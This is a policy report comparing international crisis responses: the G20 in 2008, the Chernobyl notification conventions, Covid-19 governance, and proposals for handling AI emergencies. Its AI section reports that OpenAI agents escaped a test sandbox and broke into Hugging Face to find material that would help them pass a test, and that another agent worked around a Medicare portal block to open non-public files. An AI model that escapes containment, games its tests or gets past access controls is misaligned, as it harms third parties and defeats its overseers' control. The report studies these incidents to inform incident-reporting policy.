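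On current evidence, the Fed did the most to relieve the dollar shortage, and national governments rescued the banks and chose their own stimulus. The leaders' clearest contributions were to increase the IMF's resources and to give emerging economies seats in the bodies that set financial rules. These steps mattered more for the recovery and for later crises than for stopping the panic of autumn 2008.

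### Why cooperation weakened

The agreement on stimulus broke down at the Toronto summit in June 2010. The United States wanted governments to keep supporting demand, but several European countries worried more about debt after investors lost confidence in Greece. Advanced economies promised to at least halve their deficits by 2013. Emerging economies had recovered faster and begun to worry about inflation and foreign money pushing up their currencies. The Fed's first programme of bond purchases had attracted little criticism abroad, but when the Fed began a second in November 2010, other governments accused the United States of weakening the dollar at their expense.

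In early 2009 almost every G20 member wanted more demand, so each gained when the others spent. A year later a policy that helped one member could hurt another. The G20's design had not changed, and it had no way to make any member accept a loss. Brookings (2016) found that financial reform had slowed and interest in coordination was waning. Fogarty and Park likewise judge that the G20 performed reasonably well as a crisis forum in 2008–09 but made only modest progress after 2010.

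The G20's compliance scores rose over the same period. Members kept 61.5% of their priority commitments from London and 77% of those from the Cannes summit of November 2011. Drezner concedes that the promises may have become easier to keep.

Work that standing bodies were already doing fared better. The Basel Committee negotiated the Basel III rules for banks in only about two years, and leaders approved them in Seoul in November 2010. Leaders could still raise money when a new danger appeared. In 2012, as the euro crisis worsened, G20 countries pledged more than $430 billion to the IMF, although the United States did not contribute. A leaders' forum therefore seems to work best when it can reconvene in an emergency and leaves slower work to standing bodies.

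### The conditions in 2008

The crisis hurt nearly every major country. Of the 39 economies the IMF classes as advanced, 36 shrank in at least one year between 2008 and 2010. China kept growing but depended on exports and held vast reserves in dollars, so it had little to gain from an American collapse. Shared losses had not been enough to make countries cooperate in the 1930s, but by October 2008 governments at least agreed that the panic was a common problem.

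Officials also had existing instruments and forums to use, and most of the emergency measures expanded one of them. Central banks had used swaps since the 1960s, including after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Special drawing rights dated from 1969 and the New Arrangements to Borrow from 1998. Finance officials of the G20 countries had been meeting for nine years.

Finally, some institutions could provide money at once, while measures that needed legislative approval took much longer. The Fed could create dollars without a vote in Congress, and the IMF increased its lending commitments by $50 billion between September 2008 and February 2009, before the G20's London summit added to its resources.

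These conditions can disappear. In 2010 Congress took away the Fed's power to rescue an individual firm, partly because the bailouts had been unpopular. It left the swap lines alone. The Fed made five of them permanent in 2013 and used them again in the pandemic.

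## What leaders and institutions did after Chernobyl and in the Covid-19 pandemic

Central banks could act before the leaders met in 2008 because they already controlled the dollars that other countries needed. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, governments mainly needed information from the Soviet Union, and they wrote two treaties on nuclear accidents in five months. In the Covid-19 pandemic, some governments needed vaccines that others wanted to keep. Governments spent more than three years on a pandemic treaty and still put off the detailed rules for sharing vaccines.

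### Chernobyl and the Tokyo summit

A reactor at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout on 28 April, and Moscow announced the accident that evening. The delay of nearly three days angered many Western governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Without a warning, these governments could not tell people which food to avoid.

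The IAEA had worked on this problem for years but had only voluntary guidelines. In February 1982, its board asked experts to study how countries could help one another in an emergency, and this study led to the *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984). The agency also had guidelines on reporting accidents that spread radiation across borders, and Soviet officials had helped to draft them.

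G7 leaders were due to meet in Tokyo on 4 May. Japan, the host, had a secret plan, dated 1 May and since declassified, to reaffirm the need for nuclear power and set up an international system for sharing information about accidents (The Japan Times, 2017). On his way to Tokyo, the West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, said leaders had to discuss whether to require countries to report accidents (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The United States was less keen on a declaration at first because it was negotiating with Moscow over nuclear weapons and did not want to corner the Soviet government, according to *Papers show ministry played down Chernobyl nuclear disaster*.

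On 5 May 1986, the G7 leaders agreed on a four-paragraph text, which appears in the G7 Research Group's *Statement on the Implications of the Chernobyl Nuclear Accident* (1986). They criticised the Soviet Union for failing to provide prompt and full information and called for a convention "committing the parties to report and exchange information", based on the IAEA's guidelines and completed "with the least possible delay". The IAEA (1986) sent the statement to all its members the next day, at Japan's request.

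The leaders also protected their own nuclear industries. Negotiators deleted references to "radiation" and "concerns" from a draft, and the final text predicted that nuclear power would become more widely used. According to The Japan Times, a Japanese official who worked on the summit said nobody in the government or the industry thought Japan's own plants might be dangerous.

### What the two conventions require

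The agency's board decided in May and June to have two conventions drafted. According to Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions*, experts from 62 countries finished both by mid-August. On 26 September, 94 delegations adopted them by consensus in Vienna, and 50 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed immediately. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* calls this a speed record for agreements between governments.

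The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or probably will, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government responsible must "forthwith" tell the agency and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must also promptly share what it knows about the cause, the size of the release, the weather and its own protective measures. The agency passes on the warning, and every member keeps a contact point open around the clock.

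The treaty covers military and civilian reactors, but not nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers separately promised to report weapons accidents that could affect a neighbour.

The second treaty, the *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), lets a country ask any other member, or the agency, for help. A government must answer a request promptly but may refuse it. The country that asks for help directs the work on its own territory, returns borrowed equipment, pays for any help that is not free, and normally protects foreign teams from arrest or lawsuits over their work. Members tell the agency in advance which experts and equipment they could send. Brazil made the first request in 1987, for an accident in Goiânia that killed four people after scrap collectors opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine.

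The notification treaty's weak point is that the country where the accident happens decides whether the release is serious enough to report. Boris Shcherbina, who led the Soviet investigation, said his government had been slow because it did not understand the scale of the accident or realise that radiation would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake today could believe it had no duty to notify anyone. The Dutch delegation suggested a clearer test, under which countries would voluntarily report any accident that led to emergency measures outside the plant. The conference referred this and similar proposals to the agency's board. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, defended the treaty as the most governments would accept, and pointed out that an obligation is stronger than a guideline.

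The treaty's limits showed in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive metal ruthenium-106. French scientists traced it to an area between the Volga and the Urals, but Russia denied having had an accident and no other government reported one. The levels in Europe were too low to harm anyone, so the treaty may not have applied. A duty to report AI incidents would need a similar threshold, and someone to decide when a country had crossed it.

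### How much the G7 contributed

The G7 got roughly what it asked for, but several others wanted the same result. The leaders acknowledged in their text that Blix was already arranging to visit Moscow. On 14 May the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called for an international system of prompt warning, a mechanism for mutual help, a special conference in Vienna and a stronger IAEA. In a cable of 15 May, in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Gorbachev Speeches [Chernobyl, May 1986]* (1986), an American embassy suggested that his proposals could mean a significant change in Soviet policy towards the agency, including on its budget. Austria's chancellor proposed both conventions to his parliament the same day.

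The IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987) shows that several governments claimed some of the credit at the Vienna conference. The West German delegate credited Kohl, the Soviet delegate credited Gorbachev, and the American energy secretary said his country had first proposed the assistance treaty years before. When Blix described the agency's response, he mentioned the Tokyo summit only as a sign that leaders still supported nuclear power.

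The best argument for the G7's influence concerns the notification treaty's legal form. G7 leaders called for a binding convention nine days before Gorbachev's speech. In a later letter to Blix, *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev* (1986), Gorbachev still described a convention as one possible form for the system he wanted and said he was taking other states' suggestions into account. The summit may therefore have made a treaty more likely, or at least brought it forward. The G7 deserves less credit for the second convention, on assistance, because it had only encouraged the agency's work on that subject and had not asked for a treaty.

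The agency would probably have produced some kind of notification system without the G7, because it had the guidelines, the experts and Soviet support. Soviet records from early May could change this judgement if they showed that officials drafted Gorbachev's proposals in reply to the Tokyo statement.

The leaders and the agency made little immediate progress on measures that would have placed heavier demands on governments. Blix and several delegations wanted countries to consider binding safety standards, and West European governments wanted compensation for contaminated food. Moscow refused to pay, and countries did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

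### The first months of Covid-19

When Covid-19 appeared, the International Health Regulations already required nearly every government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event might become an international emergency. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. They asked the Chinese government for details, which it sent on 3 January. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

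The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, a week after his expert advisers split over whether to do so. The declaration was the strongest alarm the regulations allowed, but governments did not have to follow the measures the WHO recommended. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the crisis at the request of the WHO's members, later called February a lost month because many governments waited to see how bad the disease would be.

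G7 leaders held a video meeting on 16 March, five days after Tedros first called the outbreak a pandemic. They promised to do "whatever is necessary" and to coordinate their research, border measures and economic policies. On 25 March their foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because Mike Pompeo, the American secretary of state, wanted it to say "Wuhan virus" and the others refused.

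The next day G20 leaders, including Presidents Trump and Xi, met by video in a meeting chaired by Saudi Arabia. They said they were injecting over $5 trillion into the world economy, but this was mostly the sum of measures that governments had decided on at home. They expressed support for the WHO and promised to help fill the gap in its budget for the emergency, but didn't name a sum. The WHO had asked for just $675 million in February. The leaders also asked it to assess weaknesses in preparedness and report to a joint meeting of finance and health ministers.

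Trump suspended American payments to the WHO on 14 April 2020, accusing it of helping China to hide the outbreak. G20 health ministers met five days later and failed to issue a joint statement, which The Guardian attributed to American objections to language supporting the WHO. On 29 May Trump announced that he was ending relations with the WHO, and in July his government gave a year's notice of withdrawal. The UN Security Council passed its first resolution on the pandemic only on 1 July, after the United States and China had argued for months over whether to mention the WHO. President Biden cancelled the withdrawal on his first day in office, 20 January 2021.

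### The money and the vaccines

The G20's most concrete early measure was to let poor countries postpone their debt payments. Finance ministers agreed on 15 April 2020 to suspend payments owed to governments from May, and Saudi Arabia's finance minister said the plan would free more than $20 billion. The ministers extended it twice, to the end of 2021. Of the 73 countries that qualified, 48 took part, and the World Bank counted $12.9 billion in suspended payments. The G20 also called on private lenders to join on similar terms, but only one did. The suspension gave borrowers more time to pay but did not reduce their debts.

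Support through the IMF's special drawing rights arrived much later than in 2009. The IMF's staff and many governments wanted to distribute them in spring 2020, but the US Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, objected that most would go to rich countries that did not need them. The Biden administration dropped the objection, and the IMF distributed a record $650 billion in August 2021, including about $275 billion to emerging and developing countries. This was 17 months after the G20 leaders' first meeting on the pandemic, whereas the allocation agreed at their London summit in 2009 had arrived in less than five months.

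The WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI ran COVAX, the main scheme for sharing vaccines. It was part of a wider effort that they launched in April 2020 with the European Commission, France and the Gates Foundation, and did not come from the G20. COVAX would buy vaccines in bulk from several manufacturers and distribute them in proportion to population. Rich countries could buy doses through it, while donors would pay for poor countries' doses. It aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021.

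Rich governments joined COVAX but also bought directly from the manufacturers. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated in the medical journal BMJ that buyers had reserved almost 7.5 billion doses by mid-November 2020. Just over half were for high-income countries, which had 14% of the world's people. By the end of that year, Gavi had raised only about $2.4 billion to buy doses for poorer countries. It had $9.6 billion by June 2021, but the money that arrived in 2021 came too late to secure early doses.

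COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. The Indian government stopped most vaccine exports in March 2021, as infections rose steeply at home. The institute did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in January 2022 and had supplied nearly two billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

G7 leaders promised at Carbis Bay in June 2021 to share 870 million vaccine doses within a year. By that October, rich countries had promised about 1.8 billion doses in total, of which 261 million had arrived, according to the People's Vaccine Alliance, a campaign group. Many of the rest were not due until 2022, so the count is better evidence of late delivery than of broken promises. The delay still mattered, because at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

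| Measure | Promised or expected | Delivered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt suspension | Over $20 billion | $12.9 billion, May 2020 to December 2021 | World Bank |
| Special drawing rights | None agreed in 2020 | $650 billion in August 2021 | IMF |
| COVAX | Two billion doses by the end of 2021 | First billion by January 2022; nearly two billion by the end of 2023 | Gavi |
| Donations from rich countries | About 1.8 billion doses | 261 million by October 2021 | People's Vaccine Alliance |

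### Why the G20 did less than in 2009

The G20's leaders did less in 2020 than in 2009 partly because the financial system needed them less. On 19 March 2020, a week before they met, the US Federal Reserve offered swap lines to nine central banks, in addition to the five that had permanent ones. Foreign central banks had borrowed about $450 billion through these lines by late May. The IMF could already lend $1 trillion, partly because of what the G20's leaders had decided in London in 2009. Governments also borrowed and spent heavily without waiting for one another. The G20 did poorly in 2020 mainly on health, help for poor countries and the speed of its decisions.

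Rivalry between the United States and China explains the failure to agree on joint statements better than it explains the failure to share vaccines. The rivalry disrupted even meetings where China had no seat, including one of the G7's foreign ministers. Yet both countries accepted the debt suspension in the same week that Trump stopped paying the WHO, and China's state lenders later suspended more debt payments than any other government's. The Biden administration rejoined the WHO and soon gave Gavi $2 billion, although relations with China remained poor. It still shared very few doses before June 2021, by which time most American adults had received at least one. The EU and India, which were not central to the rivalry, also restricted vaccine exports.

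National control of scarce goods fits the vaccine record better. In early 2021, each dose a country sent abroad was one that a voter at home did not get. A country gives up much less by offering a swap line. Governments had also held on to masks and ventilators in spring 2020, when Germany banned exports of protective equipment even to its EU neighbours. The World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports of medical goods by April 2020. Sharing became easier as production rose, as would be expected if scarcity was the main problem. During 2022, COVAX had more vaccine than many countries could use, and it began asking manufacturers to cancel or delay orders.

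The WHO's weakness made matters worse. Its approved budget for 2020–21 was about $4.8 billion, and less than a fifth of that came from fixed membership fees. Much of the rest came from donors who decided how the WHO could spend it. The WHO had no right to enter a country without permission and no large fund for buying supplies, whereas the IMF could start lending at once. But the episode with India suggests that a better-funded body would also have struggled, because COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute and money to pay, and the vaccine still stayed in India.

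Poor countries therefore seem to have been short of vaccines mainly because governments controlled scarce goods, while American policy best explains why special drawing rights came so late. The WHO's lack of money and authority contributed to both the slow warning and COVAX's late purchases. These failures don't imply that the G20 was much more generous in 2009, since countries benefited from shared stimulus but not from exporting scarce vaccines.

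### The council and the board

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by former New Zealand prime minister Helen Clark and former Liberian president Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, recommended a Global Health Threats Council of heads of state and government. Its report, *COVID-19: Make It the Last Pandemic*, proposed that the UN General Assembly set up the council. The council would keep leaders' attention on pandemics between emergencies, monitor whether countries were preparing, and publicly criticise those that were not.

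The panel argued that health ministers do not control enough of the government. They cannot close a border, lift an export ban or approve a large emergency budget on their own. Leaders can, but in February 2020 most had paid too little attention to the WHO's alarm. A council that met regularly might have made them responsible for responding to it.

The second proposal came from a panel appointed by the G20. Its chairs were Tharman Shanmugaratnam of Singapore, World Trade Organization head Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala and the American economist Lawrence Summers. The panel's report, *A Global Deal for Our Pandemic Age*, published in July, recommended a Global Health Threats Board of finance and health ministers from the G20 and some other countries. The board would have a permanent secretariat and oversee a new fund with $10 billion a year. That September, a European commission led by the former Italian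 prime minister Mario Monti suggested a similar board and cited the Financial Stability Board as its example.

The case for the board was mainly financial. Finance ministries treated pandemics as a matter for health budgets and foreign aid, even though Covid-19 had cost the world economy trillions of dollars. A board could have identified gaps between institutions, as the Financial Stability Board does in finance, and pressed each government to pay its share. But its members would have had less power at home than bank supervisors do. A health minister could have agreed to share vaccines and then been overruled in cabinet. The council would have handled this better because its members could overrule their ministers.

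Critics objected that either institution would weaken the WHO, whose constitution makes it the "directing and co-ordinating authority" on international health. Governments might send their senior people and money to the new body, leaving the WHO with technical work and the blame when something went wrong. Countries outside the G20 also objected to the board because a small group of mostly large economies would set priorities for the WHO's 194 members.

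Both panels answered this objection by proposing that the WHO receive more money that donors could not earmark, and the Independent Panel also wanted it to have the power to investigate outbreaks at short notice. The G20's panel said that the board would complement the WHO and draw on its staff. Besides, the most important decisions of 2020 and 2021, about who got vaccines, were made outside the WHO. The objection is still serious against the board because the board has a fund attached, and whoever controls $10 billion a year has more influence over preparedness than an organisation with a quarter of that. It is less persuasive against a council that answered to the General Assembly, controlled little money and told leaders to act on the WHO's warnings.

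### What governments adopted instead

Governments created neither body. In Rome in October 2021, G20 leaders set up a Joint Finance-Health Task Force, where officials from finance and health ministries could exchange plans. The WHO hosted its secretariat. In 2022 the World Bank established a Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries improve their laboratories, disease surveillance and health workforce. It had $1.4 billion in pledges when the G20 launched it in Bali that November. The WHO and the World Bank had estimated that the world needed to spend an extra $10.5 billion a year.

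The WHO's members kept political oversight within the organisation. Its executive board formed a standing committee on health emergencies in May 2022, and the members agreed to raise their fixed fees gradually to cover half of the core budget. Tedros had suggested his own leaders' council, linked to the WHO, but governments did not create that either. The declaration from the General Assembly's high-level meeting on pandemics in September 2023 did not include one.

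Governments also amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm than the one Tedros declared in January 2020. The changes took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them. The United States rejected them in July 2025.

The larger project was a new treaty, which WHO members began negotiating after a special session in late 2021. The World Health Assembly, where all the members meet, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against, and 11 abstained, including Russia and Italy. The United States had stopped negotiating after Trump in January ordered a second withdrawal from the WHO.

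Under the agreement, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data from dangerous new viruses and bacteria. Manufacturers that joined the system would aim to make 20% of their production of vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO during a pandemic. They would donate at least half of that and sell the rest at affordable prices. The agreement explicitly denies the WHO any power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination.

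Negotiators could not agree on how the exchange would work, so they left it to an annex. Developing countries did not want to hand over samples without a firm promise of vaccines in return, while countries with large drug companies worried about discouraging research. The Assembly set a deadline of May 2026 for the annex. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it. The agreement is almost certainly not in force in December 2026, because national parliaments rarely act that fast.

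The WHO also has less money to carry it out. The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026, and members had already cut the planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to $4.2 billion. American companies may still join the sharing system voluntarily, but their government will have no obligation to let the doses leave the country.

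## Who would respond to an international AI emergency

After Chernobyl and at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, other countries got too little information and got it too late. Something similar happened with AI in 2026, though with far less harm. AI agents built by OpenAI got into an Australian government website in June and into the systems of the company Hugging Face in July. No international body appears to have had a role in handling either incident, and none is responsible for handling a worse one.

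Responding to an AI emergency takes six steps: detecting the problem, finding out who or what caused it, warning other states, containing the problem technically, making the political decisions and holding an inquiry afterwards. The two incidents give a first indication of how long some of these steps take.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment meant to have no open access to the internet. The models found a way out and broke into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test. In its August technical report, OpenAI described these actions as unintended and gave most of the dates below.

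| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the first breach |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity during a test, but staff on call let the test continue | 14 before |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes it offline | 6 before |
| 8 July | Agents in new tests reach the internet | 3 before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 0–2 after |
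| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | 5 after |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 10 after |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | 46 after |

The victim, Hugging Face, was the first to notice the intrusion, and detected it largely with the help of its own AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It also went to law enforcement but could not tell them who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data.

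OpenAI concedes that some of the signals it saw could have triggered an earlier response. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet without permission. After the discovery of 5 July, the company rebuilt the software service and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, the FBI already knew of the attack by the time OpenAI noticed the breach.

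OpenAI moved faster once it recognised a problem. Its staff began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert on 19 July, but the company did not stop all training and use of the main model involved until 25 July.

### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when Medicare's statistics portal blocked one of its requests. The agent worked around the block, opened non-public files and wrote files onto an internal server, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed", quoted in SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

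| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI discovers this in a review of its agents' activity | 44–74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the incident to the government's cybersecurity centre | 89 |
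| 19–20 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 93–94 |
| 23 September | Albanese speaks to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and tells the public | 97 |

Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The company waited between 10 and 40 days to send the email, depending on when in August it found the incident. But for at least 44 of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. A duty to warn Australia would not have helped then, because the company had nothing to report.

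Australia was responsible for some of the delay. The email took five days to reach the cybersecurity centre and another four or five to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on officials' emails and texts, also describes delays and worries in Canberra.

The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government still set up a taskforce to review how it responds to cyber incidents involving AI. A similar delay after an intrusion into a power grid or a hospital could lead to deaths.

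### Who can act today

Companies and national governments carry out almost every step of an emergency response. Leaders can do little in the first hours except make decisions that nobody below them has the authority to make. They can do more beforehand, by giving officials the powers and contacts they will need.

| Step | Who can act today | Speed so far | What leaders can add |
|---|---|---|---|
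| Detection | Developers, victims, national cyber agencies | Days for Hugging Face; over six weeks for Medicare | A duty on developers to monitor their models during tests |
| Attribution | Developers, police, intelligence agencies | Nine days for Hugging Face | Shared evidence and joint statements |
| Warning other states | Developers and governments | 84 days for Medicare | Reporting duties and contact points open day and night |
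| Technical containment | Developers, cloud companies, victims | Under six hours from OpenAI's alert of 19 July | Legal power to order a shutdown |
| Political decisions | National governments, the Security Council | About a week from an American order on access to talks at the G7 | Reassurance for rivals and access for allies |
| Later inquiry | Developers, national governments | About six weeks to OpenAI's report | A right for affected countries to take part |

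The speeds are rough because they come from very few cases, none of them an emergency. A developer might react faster if people were dying, but it might also face a much harder task, for example if someone had copied the model onto computers the developer did not control.

### Attacks with no named attacker

OpenAI and Hugging Face established who was responsible by comparing records. On 20 July they found that they were investigating the same stolen login details. They could make this connection because OpenAI had logs of its agents' actions and was willing to share its findings. If a criminal ran an openly available model on private computers, the developer would not have such logs.

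The British and Canadian governments face that kind of uncertainty now. Late in 2026 a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity pointed to AI tools, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. Investigators have not established who was responsible. Burnham also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, but gave no breakdown.

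Global News (2026) reported that an apparent attack on Canadian federal systems affected at least 4,600 people and organisations, and about 125,000 documents in an online export control system. The government described the attack as AI-enabled. On 3 December the AI minister, Evan Solomon, declined to give details of the investigation, and the government has not publicly named an attacker.

An "AI-enabled" attack is one in which the attacker used AI tools. A government that uses the phrase may still not know who the attacker was, which model they used, whether a person chose the target, or whether that person worked for a state. Nothing published so far connects the two attacks to each other or to OpenAI's agents.

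Governments have often taken months to blame someone publicly for a cyberattack. The WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals in May 2017, but the United States did not formally accuse North Korea until that December. Leaders cannot make the forensic work much faster, but they can tell their intelligence agencies to share evidence with allies and agree to name the culprit together. They can also hold off on accusing anyone, since quickly blaming a foreign state could turn an accident into a political crisis if the cause was an AI agent that escaped from a test.

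### Getting a warning to the right person

Governments already have several ways to warn one another about cyber incidents. In 1997 the G8 countries created a 24-hour network of police contacts who can ask one another to preserve electronic evidence. UN members opened a directory of contact points for cyber incidents in May 2024, and more than 100 states have joined.

But these arrangements link governments, and the longest delay in the Medicare case came before any government knew. Unlike a state bound by the Chernobyl conventions, a developer has no international duty to notify anyone.

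A few laws and codes now require developers to report incidents to domestic authorities. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice promise to send the European Commission's AI Office a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The British plan would also include a reporting duty. The Californian and European rules probably would not cover an incident as small as the one in Australia, and neither set of rules requires a developer to warn the government of the country affected.

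Leaders could close much of this gap without a new institution. Each government could require its developers to report serious incidents to one office, staff that office around the clock, and pass warnings to any affected country. In the Medicare incident, this could have saved some of the 10 to 40 days after OpenAI's discovery and most of the time the email spent inside the Australian government.

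### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China want a direct channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They first discussed an emergency line for AI at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023. Officials met in Switzerland the following year, but the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the discussion to export controls. In November 2024, the two governments agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

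The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing these talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's model Mythos alarmed American and Chinese officials. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two presidents agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When they met again in Washington in September, they added the incident channel.

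The governments published separate accounts of that agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry said the leaders had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House announced much the same but called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term, although the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI".

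The more important gap, which appears in both accounts, is the lack of clear rules for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, then warned that the talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

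Experts disagree on where the threshold should be. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, the incident would have required a warning under Triolo's threshold but not under Chan's.

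A low threshold would produce many trivial reports, which officials might learn to ignore, but a high one could leave them arguing for days over whether a case qualified, while the other country might already have found the intruder and suspected an attack. It is probably safer to let technical staff exchange minor reports routinely and keep a separate, much higher threshold for alerting leaders. Triolo also thinks both governments would first need rules that make their own companies report serious incidents. Without them, the American official on the line might know less about an incident than its Chinese victim.

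On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the dialogue had begun but that the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he warned his audience to have no illusions about the differences between the two countries.

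Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The White House had not issued its own account when HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* appeared.

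Bessent presented a different result as one of the trip's main achievements. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, but elsewhere in the interview he spoke only of a "major military operation" (quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A drone that selected its own target would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. VOA reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, so nobody can check which version the leaders meant.

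By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the channel was operating, though they may have tested it privately. Trump and Xi could announce who will answer the calls at their next meeting, which officials expect to be at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What earlier hotlines suggest

A working hotline would not guarantee that the other side answers. China and the United States agreed on a telephone link between their presidents in 1998. A year later, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in what the US government called a mistake, and President Jiang Zemin did not speak to President Bill Clinton for a week. The two defence ministries got their own link in 2008. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

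Direct contact has helped when both sides wanted to talk. In October 2020, American intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that none was coming. An AI incident might require a similar call. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

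Chinese leaders have also suspended military talks in anger over other matters, as in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. An AI channel might be harder to suspend if engineers used it every week for small incidents, since the two presidents would not have to decide each time whether to answer. The dispute over chips could still disrupt it. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced American chips in foreign data centres. China's government protested, but the meeting went ahead.

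The September agreement also covered faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The two lines would complement each other, because technical staff could establish that an AI agent had escaped, but only a military commander or a president could credibly assure the other side that no attack was under way.

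### The June dispute over access

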